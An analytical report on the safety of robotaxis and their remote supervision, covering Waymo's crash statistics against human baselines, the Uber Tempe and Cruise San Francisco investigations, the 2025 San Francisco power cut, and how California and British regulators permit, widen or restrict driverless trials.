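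The result depends heavily on this judgement. Federal files record police involvement in 16% of all companies' discarded crashes. If the same share of Waymo's 308 discarded crashes involved police, and all of those police-involved crashes belong in the comparison, Waymo's crash rate would be about 44% below the human rate, rather than 68%. This estimate is pessimistic, since people may call the police simply because a car has no driver.

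The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it was. The model classed 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as too minor to report because the text never mentioned the police.

On the human side, drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects its human injury rate upwards for this. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland. The human baselines end up very far apart:

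| Injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Waymo's cars, all cities | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Reduction, all cities | 81% | 82% |

The reductions agree because Waymo's rate and the human baseline differ between the two studies by nearly the same factor. Waymo's rate differs partly because the IIHS study left out minor complaints of pain. An analyst who took Waymo's rate from one study and the human rate from the other would get a reduction of 55% or 93%, depending on which rate came from which study. A city that receives such a percentage from a company should therefore ask how the company selected the crashes and the baseline.

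Even the mileage of human drivers is uncertain. In the official figures, driving in San Francisco rose by 29% from 2023 to 2024 while driving in Phoenix fell by 18%, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be an error. Their checks suggest any error has little effect on the overall result.

### Roads, hours and empty cars

Both comparisons leave out motorways, where Waymo's cars did not drive without a human during the IIHS study. Neither adjusts for the time of day. Crashes are more frequent late at night, so the comparisons are unfair to robotaxis if they do a larger share of their driving then than humans do. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The cities get hardly any snow, so the record is no guide to winter driving.

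The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. That average is the right baseline for judging whether the fleet makes the streets safer than they are now, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee remains unconvinced that safety results from US cities will carry over to London's complex roads.

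A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that crashes that inflate an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction.

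### Software versions and deaths

Waymo pools all driverless miles across software versions. That is reasonable for judging the past effect of the service, but it can hide a bad update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and the fleet drove 10 million miles with it, the pooled rate would rise by less than 4%, which would be easy to miss. Separate counts would show about 13 injury crashes for the new version instead of the normal 7. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, the fleet drove 10 million miles in two and a half weeks, so a regulator with counts for each version could become suspicious within a month.

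Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison. Waymo has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles without a death, but it does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers the mileage too small. At the human rate in the IIHS study, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo's cars had had at most one. The serious injury figures suggest that the cars probably prevent deaths too, but those figures would barely reflect a kind of crash that is rare and nearly always fatal.

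### Remote staff in daily service

Waymo's crash record reflects the performance of both its cars and their remote staff, but the public knows much less about the staff. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask about their remote staff. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven companies, including the lorry company Aurora (2026), answered by letter but refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

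Figures in Waymo's letter imply that its remote assistants give each trip at most 106 seconds of help on average. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though not every car is on the road at once. Together they work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet makes 400,000 paid trips and drives more than 4 million miles. Each hour of an assistant's time therefore covers about 34 trips and 340 miles.

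Waymo therefore has too few assistants to supervise each car continuously, but they could still help the cars often. Waymo writes that an exchange typically lasts seconds. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the same staff could answer five requests on every trip. The real number is probably much lower, because assistants need spare time for busy periods and do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. Waymo adds that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen.

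Motional reports that unusual static obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and cause about 6% now. The reasons for these interactions have therefore changed, but their total number could have risen or fallen.

| Company | Where the remote staff sit | One-way delay | Working time | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | Shifts of about 9 hours | No; a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph is unused outside training |
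| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | About 7.5 hours of active work | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | Not given | 12-hour shifts | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 7 hours 45 minutes with breaks | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not given | No |
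| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | Not given | No |

These delays are one-way, whereas Germany's 0.2-second limit covers the round trip. A message from a Waymo car to the Philippines and back takes about half a second. A delay that long matters little for an assistant who only approves a detour, but it would matter more for Tesla's staff, who can drive the car. Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

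Working conditions, like the delays, vary between companies. May Mobility's staff take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour day or night shifts. None of the companies reports in its letter whether mistakes become more common late in a shift, although they say they log or record their remote sessions, which would let them check.

### Why other fleets are harder to judge

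Nuro, first known for small delivery vehicles with no room for a driver, reports over 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads with no at-fault incidents. The total does not separate delivery vehicles from cars, or driverless miles from miles with a safety driver. "No at-fault incidents" also excludes any crash that Nuro blames on someone else.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars were, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 71% chance of driving 1.7 million miles without such a crash. We would expect Nuro's result from a good system, but a system several times worse could easily have achieved it too.

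Even less safety data exists for robots that are not road vehicles. Innok's announcements give no count of injuries over its robots' 500,000 operating hours. If there were none, the upper limit on the injury rate would be one per 167,000 hours, but this would apply mostly to industrial sites. Pavement robots also have no obvious human baseline, because they might replace a bicycle courier, a van or a customer walking to the shop, and each endangers other people to a different degree. For delivery drones, it is also unclear whether to measure risk per flight, hour or kilometre, since much of the danger may lie in take-off and landing.

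### What companies must report

A 2021 order from the US road safety agency NHTSA makes the car comparisons possible. Companies must report crashes on public roads if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. This prevents them from omitting a crash because a human took over just before impact. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, but since June 2025 its damage threshold has been closer to the one for police reports. California has required companies to report any damage during testing since 2014.

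IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) emphasises that nobody has to report mileage to the federal government. Waymo publishes its own voluntarily, so the rate studies cover only Waymo. Incident counts without mileage can cause needless alarm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds 537 matching incidents in the federal files for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, but Waymo, which files about two thirds of the reports, roughly tripled its driverless mileage between those years.

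The files also need a lot of cleaning because several companies may report the same crash, and each may send updates. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They read every description, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommend that NHTSA require companies to report mileage by month and place, and who or what was driving immediately before impact.

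The second recommendation matters more for remote supervision. The form does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of its driverless cars, although it has remote assistants, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were listed with no operator, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. Researchers therefore cannot use this field to find out whether crashes are more common while someone is giving remote advice.

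The largest omission from these safety records is crashes that remote assistants prevent. If an assistant sees a cyclist coming and rejects a car's plan to pull out, no collision occurs and there is nothing to report. California's reports on immobilised vehicles and hard braking come slightly closer to recording such events. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance. Waymo already logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, so reporting monthly counts of requests and of plans that assistants rejected should take it little extra work.

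## What accident investigations show about remote supervision

Crash statistics for a fleet rarely show what a supervisor saw or could have done. After a serious failure, investigators can sometimes reconstruct this from logs, video and interviews. Three American cases have unusually detailed records: a test car with a safety operator at the wheel, a driverless taxi with remote staff in another state, and a whole fleet that needed help during a power cut.

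### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, matched the car's logs with video of the operator. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

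| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and expects her to stay put or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
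| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second without an alarm | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, which happened at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The system had over five seconds to detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. But each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path without them. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, although the company trained its operators for this.

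Uber built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the system braked hard only if the maximum allowed braking of 7 m/s² could still prevent a collision, and not if it could only reduce the impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, by a simple calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up pressure. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided the collision in 17. Volvo had an interest in this result, but in a British test with a dummy, the standard car also stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

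Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. An average takeover takes about that long, so even a careful operator would have had little time to spare, and a remote supervisor would have had even less.

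The operator had three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a reward for her performance. Uber banned phones and had a camera pointed at her, but managers rarely reviewed the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars, which let it run more of them. The remaining operator took over the job of noting unusual events on a tablet, which gave her a legitimate reason to look away from the road.

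The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed poor oversight by both Uber and Arizona among the contributing factors. The contributing factors matter more to a regulator, because operators at other companies will get bored too. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would keep its operators attentive. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. In November 2019, the NTSB found that Arizona still had no safety-focused approval process. It recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for keeping operators attentive, and have experts review the plan before issuing a permit.

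Uber changed more than the state did. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A new camera system warned operators who looked away for several seconds and alerted their supervisors. Uber also dropped the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. It may therefore have needed the pause partly because it had been testing at speeds too high for an immature system.

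### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) published an inquiry into the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over instead of staying put. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map made it search for a better place to stop. It could have driven on for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the car stopped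 earlier only because her legs made a wheel slip and the software registered a fault.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as the woman landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it waited about half a second. Companies often advertise their cars' fast reactions, so it seems fair to expect better than human performance here. Exponent and Koopman agree about the second movement, since Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have stayed put and investigated.

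Remote staff could not have prevented the car from moving off. It paused for only about a twentieth of a second, according to Koopman, which is a quarter of the delay that Germany allows for the radio link alone. The staff, contractors in Arizona, did not watch each car continuously. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car came to rest at 8.8 seconds, so someone who connected at five seconds would have had less than four seconds to understand the scene and stop it. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving off.

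It is less clear what the staff understood. When a colleague interviewed them about a week later, one remote operator described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the staff seem to have known of the dragging almost immediately. The interview notes support a weaker conclusion, that the staff saw a person hit and the car moving but may not have realised she was underneath it. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise had laid off much of its workforce. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) noted that the inquiry could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, although it reconstructed nearly every other detail.

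The information also travelled slowly within Cruise. According to Luu's notes on the inquiry, the response team first classified the crash as minor. A video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but nobody received a notification until 6:28. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved, and told colleagues at 3:45.

### What Cruise told the regulators

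By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA had asked whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped underneath. In notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". But Cruise's staff did not mention it at the NHTSA meeting. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video. They took the same approach with the California DMV.

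City officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day, but left the dragging out of its first two written reports. According to Luu, a paralegal submitted the second report without knowing that anything was missing.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid rides. According to a declaration in its files (CPUC, 2023), a Cruise representative said the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The declaration states that he did not mention that the car moved another 20 feet, or offer a video. Cruise's employees maintain that the commission declined an offer to see the video.

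Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. It could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM. The firm's criticism of Cruise is therefore more convincing than its conclusion about intent. Cruise's staff also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, when senior members of the communications team already knew it had moved again.

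On 24 October, the California DMV indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In its order, the DMV objected that Cruise's omission had hindered the agency's ability to judge the cars' safety. In early November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The CPUC ordered the company to explain why it should not face a penalty. San Francisco had earlier asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting such fleets expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

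### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger one, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

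The city's dispatchers, however, repeatedly had to call Waymo and wait on hold. The figure of 7,000 crossings is consistent with these calls and with the long stops that the California State Assembly cites, because a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove on could count as both a crossing and a long stop.

The backlog is surprising if requests are as short as Waymo suggests. If about 70 assistants were on duty, as in early 2026, and each answer took 20 seconds, they could have approved all 7,000 crossings in 33 minutes. Either most requests came within a short period, or each took much longer than usual, perhaps because an assistant had to study a junction full of stranded cars. Some cars may also have been unable to reach the assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also disabled mobile networks, which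 Waymo's explanation does not mention. More assistants would help with a backlog, but not with cars that had lost their connection.

The stranded cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, someone might have had to free certain cars before others could move. An assistant who handles each request separately may approve a manoeuvre for a car that has nowhere to go, while the request from the car blocking it waits further back in the queue. The control room would need a person or a program with an overview of the whole street.

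Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests to remote assistants, but it also removes a human check. Before accepting such a change, a regulator would want to know how often assistants had answered "no" to these requests.

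California's April 2026 rules address the unanswered calls, but they do not specify how many simultaneous requests a company must be able to handle. Their deadline for clearing an emergency zone is of little use if the message cannot reach the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that a fleet would cope with an earthquake. A company could provide some of this proof by disconnecting part of its fleet on a closed site and having the rest call for help at the same time.

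### Common mechanisms

A permit that merely requires a "safe stop" would not have kept the Cruise car from moving when it should have stayed still, or got the many stalled Waymo cars out of the way. Koopman notes that "minimal risk condition" means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. The permit therefore has to distinguish between situations. After any contact with a person, the robot should stay still until someone has checked around and underneath it. If the traffic lights are out, it should be able to clear the junction without help. Similarly, a pavement robot might have to stay still after bumping into a pedestrian but leave a level crossing even if it has lost its connection.

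In the Tempe and Cruise crashes, the companies brought in a person too late. Uber's system sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and Cruise's staff connected after the car had begun to pull over. An authority can find this kind of weakness before a test begins by asking for a timeline of each possible emergency that shows when the supervisor receives a warning and what the robot does in the meantime. If the robot acts before anyone could respond, the supervisor does not count as a safeguard for that emergency.

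Supervision that exists only on paper is hard to detect from an application, but a small audit can reveal it. The Tempe operator was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on her final trip, so an auditor who checked ten random moments from that time would have had a 98% chance of catching her at least once. An auditor could check a control room in the same way if the company records where its supervisors are looking. These checks would not show whether the supervisors understood what they saw, so the audit should also include staged hazards.

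Even attentive, well-trained supervisors can fail when many robots request help at once. An authority reviewing a company's plan for peak demand should also ask which events would cut the connection. Waymo's confirmation requests made sense when its fleet was small, so an authority should review such precautions whenever the number of robots grows.

Incomplete reporting can hide all of these problems. The DMV depended on Cruise to choose a video, play it over a working connection and point out what mattered. A permit could instead require the company to automatically send the original video and speed data from the ten seconds before and after an accident. Germany already uses this period for data from remotely driven vehicles. In the Cruise case, it would have covered all of the dragging, which ended 8.8 seconds after the impact. The company should also have to preserve the remote staff's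 accounts, ideally by having them write a statement before their shift ends.

### What the cases cannot show about frequency

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone badly or publicly wrong. They don't write long reports about supervisors who stop a robot in time. The cases can therefore show that a type of failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often supervision fails or whether remote supervisors do worse than people on site. All three involve cars on American roads. When a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the only record may be an entry in the company's log.

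Even when the distance driven is known, one accident gives only a very rough estimate of the accident rate. The Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. For one injury in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the injury rate runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the injury prompted the calculation.

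A single death can be strong evidence against a system. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, which is roughly 560,000 miles. At the average American death rate, human drivers would have less than a 1% chance of a fatal crash over that distance. Uber also tested elsewhere, so its total mileage was higher and this comparison overstates the evidence against its cars. But it was reasonable for Arizona to suspend the tests after one death.

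Better records of ordinary supervision would help more than further accident reports. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It usually checked videos only after someone reported a possible violation, and it kept no record of checks that found nothing, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was among its operators. If Uber had checked videos at random and logged every result, it could have estimated this before the crash.

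## How regulators have decided to widen, hold or end a trial

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than eight weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in the city. Records of such decisions show what a company asked for, what evidence it offered and what the authority allowed. They are weaker evidence of whether the authority decided well, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had refused.

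### The San Francisco vote of August 2023

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers for money. Before the CPUC voted on expanding paid service, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of San Francisco, and Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board. Both companies wanted to charge at all hours across the city, with no cap on the number of cars.

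The city's transport agencies and fire department objected. Since the start of the year, the fire department had logged 55 incidents of driverless cars getting in its way, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine. The city wanted a gradual expansion rather than a ban, with limits on the fleet and better data on blocked streets before each step.

The companies pointed to their safety records. Waymo had reported no injuries in its first million miles without a driver, and Cruise had reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over the same distance. Several disability groups supported them because a blind person can ride in a driverless car without depending on a driver's goodwill. But a million miles is a short distance for judging safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study later used a human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cities. At that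 rate, an average human driver would have a 23% chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash.

The CPUC's requirements, set in 2020, mostly concerned passengers. A company needed a DMV permit and a plan for keeping its riders safe. The requirements did not limit how often a car could block a fire engine, so the city's strongest evidence was not relevant to anything the companies had to prove. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed in their potential to make roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, thought the commission should first find out more about the effect on emergency services.

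Eight days after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. In October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Waymo kept its permits and has since built a good safety record. The commission had let both companies take the same large step on similar evidence, which suggests that it could not tell from this evidence which system was better. The smaller steps that the city wanted might not have prevented the October crash, but they would have put fewer cars on the street while the authorities learned how each system behaved.

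### California's mileage thresholds

The California DMV's current rules, adopted in April 2026, set three stages for reaching commercial service. A company first tests with a driver in the car, then without one, and may then apply to offer a service. The table shows how many miles a vehicle designed to need no driver must complete in automated mode before each step. It combines the DMV's testing rules with its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

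| Step | Cars | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start driverless testing | 50,000 with a driver | 10,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Widen a driverless test | 25,000 with a driver | 10,000 with a driver | 250,000 with a driver |
| Start commercial service | 50,000 more without a driver | 10,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |
| Widen a commercial service | 25,000, with or without a driver | 10,000, with or without a driver | 250,000, with or without a driver |

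Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete 50,000 miles in 50 days. That is enough to expose common faults, but it provides little evidence about how often the cars crash. Cars with ten times the rate of police-reportable crashes per mile of the human drivers in the insurance institute's study would still have a 13% chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash, and a higher chance if the test drivers prevented some crashes.

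Meeting the mileage thresholds also does not guarantee approval. A company must describe its safety case and report its collisions, system failures and hard braking from the past year, but the rules set no number of collisions that would bar it from the next stage. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the DMV decides whether an application is sufficient. For commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

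A change in the reporting rules makes the California DMV's judgement harder. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated mode ended, even if a test driver took over only as a precaution. They now report only takeovers made because a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. The DMV says the old reports offered no meaningful insight into safety, and they did mix dangerous moments with routine ones. But the new reports may leave out accidents that the driver prevented. If a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company may decide that nothing malfunctioned and not report the event.

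### Which changes count as widening

Seven changes to a driverless test require new miles and an updated safety case:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- different days or hours
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on rain
- a new make or model of vehicle

For most of these, the rule addresses a weakness of the Hamburg pilot, whose daytime record could not justify driving at night. A company in California that wants to extend its driverless test into the night must first go back to testing with a driver. The speed rule is more lenient than it looks, because a company may raise its limit from 25 to 40 mph without logging new test miles, even though a car at 40 mph has more than two and a half times the kinetic energy.

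The list does not include adding cars of an approved model. A company that goes from 10 cars to 500 must file a form and pay a fee, but it need not drive more test miles. The risk per trip may stay the same, but 500 cars that stop at once block far more junctions than 10 do, as the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco showed. The list also omits giving each remote assistant more cars to look after, although companies probably have a stronger financial reason to attempt this than any other expansion.

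Software updates are missing too. An early draft would have required companies to send the DMV a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change. The DMV dropped this requirement after companies complained that "material" was unclear and the work would be burdensome. It can still ask for the current version at any time, but it has to know that it has a reason to ask. By contrast, Germany's rules for remotely driven vehicles keep a changed vehicle off the road until the authority agrees.

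A testing permit lasts two years, and that period restarts whenever the DMV approves a request to widen the test. A company that widens its driverless test every 18 months will therefore never reach an ordinary renewal, so the DMV would have to review the older parts of the test each time the company applies to widen it.

### Restricting a service instead of ending it

In 2023 the DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet. Under the new rules it can order a company to shrink its fleet, reduce its operating area or hours, or put a person in the vehicle. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit, but acts at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can demand a hearing within 60 days. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied.

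In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo, the largest operator, from California freeways after recent incidents, saying its cars posed an imminent hazard there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public about a year earlier. The comparisons of its cars with human drivers excluded freeways, so the ban does not contradict their favourable results.

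The power to restrict a trial makes it easier for regulators to act early. An authority that can only do nothing or shut down a service thousands of people use each day tends to wait for stronger proof. But regulators may also use a partial restriction to avoid a necessary suspension, for instance when the fault lies in how the software recognises people and so exists on every road.

The California DMV excluded driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds, including heavy lorries, until April 2026. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reported in August that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive test permits. A lorry company may complete up to 400,000 of its 500,000 test miles in other states if the conditions there are the same or comparable in road type, speed, climate and signs. That is sensible for desert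 motorways that look much the same in Texas, but the DMV must still judge whether the remaining 100,000 miles include enough of the conditions peculiar to California, such as fog in the Central Valley.

### Britain's permit scheme

Britain, by contrast, considers whether a vehicle can drive itself separately from whether a town wants the service. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers in automated vehicles, with or without a safety driver. According to the guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the Vehicle Certification Agency assesses whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and in which conditions. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency assesses the application for the service and later monitors it.

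If the service resembles a taxi or private-hire service, every licensing authority in whose area it would run must consent. Each authority has six weeks to decide. It can refuse for reasons of local policy, such as empty cars circling between trips, but must give its reasons in writing. A refusal blocks the permit, and the law provides no specific appeal. If an authority doesn't respond in time, or refuses without giving reasons, it is treated as having consented. This is less worrying than the AI Act's rule on tacit approval, because a missed deadline here doesn't remove the need for a safety assessment. The government only consults the authorities that manage the roads.

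An authority can formally answer only yes or no, so one that would accept 20 cars but not 200 has to negotiate the number before the six weeks begin. It also receives no application fee for making the decision. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), 12 of the 17 local authorities that commented on the plan not to charge application fees at first opposed it, mostly because they were worried about paying for the consent decision. An authority without money for this work may well let the deadline pass.

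A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for only 12 to 18 months. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit for serious or repeated traffic offences, serious safety concerns, repeated disruption to traffic or an unacceptable delay to an emergency worker. San Francisco's fire department reported delays to its crews from driverless cars in 2023. The government must ordinarily notify the permit holder and hear its response before acting. In urgent cases, it can suspend the permit or change it temporarily and hear the response afterwards.

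Unusually, the government may also act on a permit if an expectation stated by the applicant does not come true. For example, it could act if a company predicted one blocked junction a month and caused five. Such forecasts could become a good substitute for an official threshold, which nobody yet knows how to set, provided the government requires them to include numbers. Otherwise, applicants will have a strong incentive to keep them vague.

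A similar ground covers false statements of fact, even if the applicant did not know they were false, but only in the application process. It would not cover leaving information out of a meeting after an accident, as Cruise did, so the government would need a permit condition that requires full reporting.

### Why London's first service had drivers

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that the city's transport authority, Transport for London, had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. Customers could be matched with one of these cars at no extra cost, or choose an ordinary car instead.

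The companies had not used the new permit. TfL licensed the cars as private-hire vehicles, which must have a driver at the wheel who remains legally responsible for the whole trip. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, calls the reason for the driver legal rather than technical. This is only partly convincing, because the licence explains why a driver was legally required but does not show that the car could have managed without one. To remove the driver, Wayve would have to pass the vehicle assessment as well as obtain a permit.

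No operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process by 4 September, according to Popa. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee described driverless passenger services as still to come, and it seems that no driverless permit had been announced in Britain by early December.

The companies gave the city more control by taking the older private-hire route than they would have under the new permit scheme. TfL can license private-hire services itself, but under the permit scheme it can only consent or refuse. The committee wants the government to give TfL the power to license driverless services. In October, TfL had not yet published its criteria for consent, so an applicant would have had to guess them.

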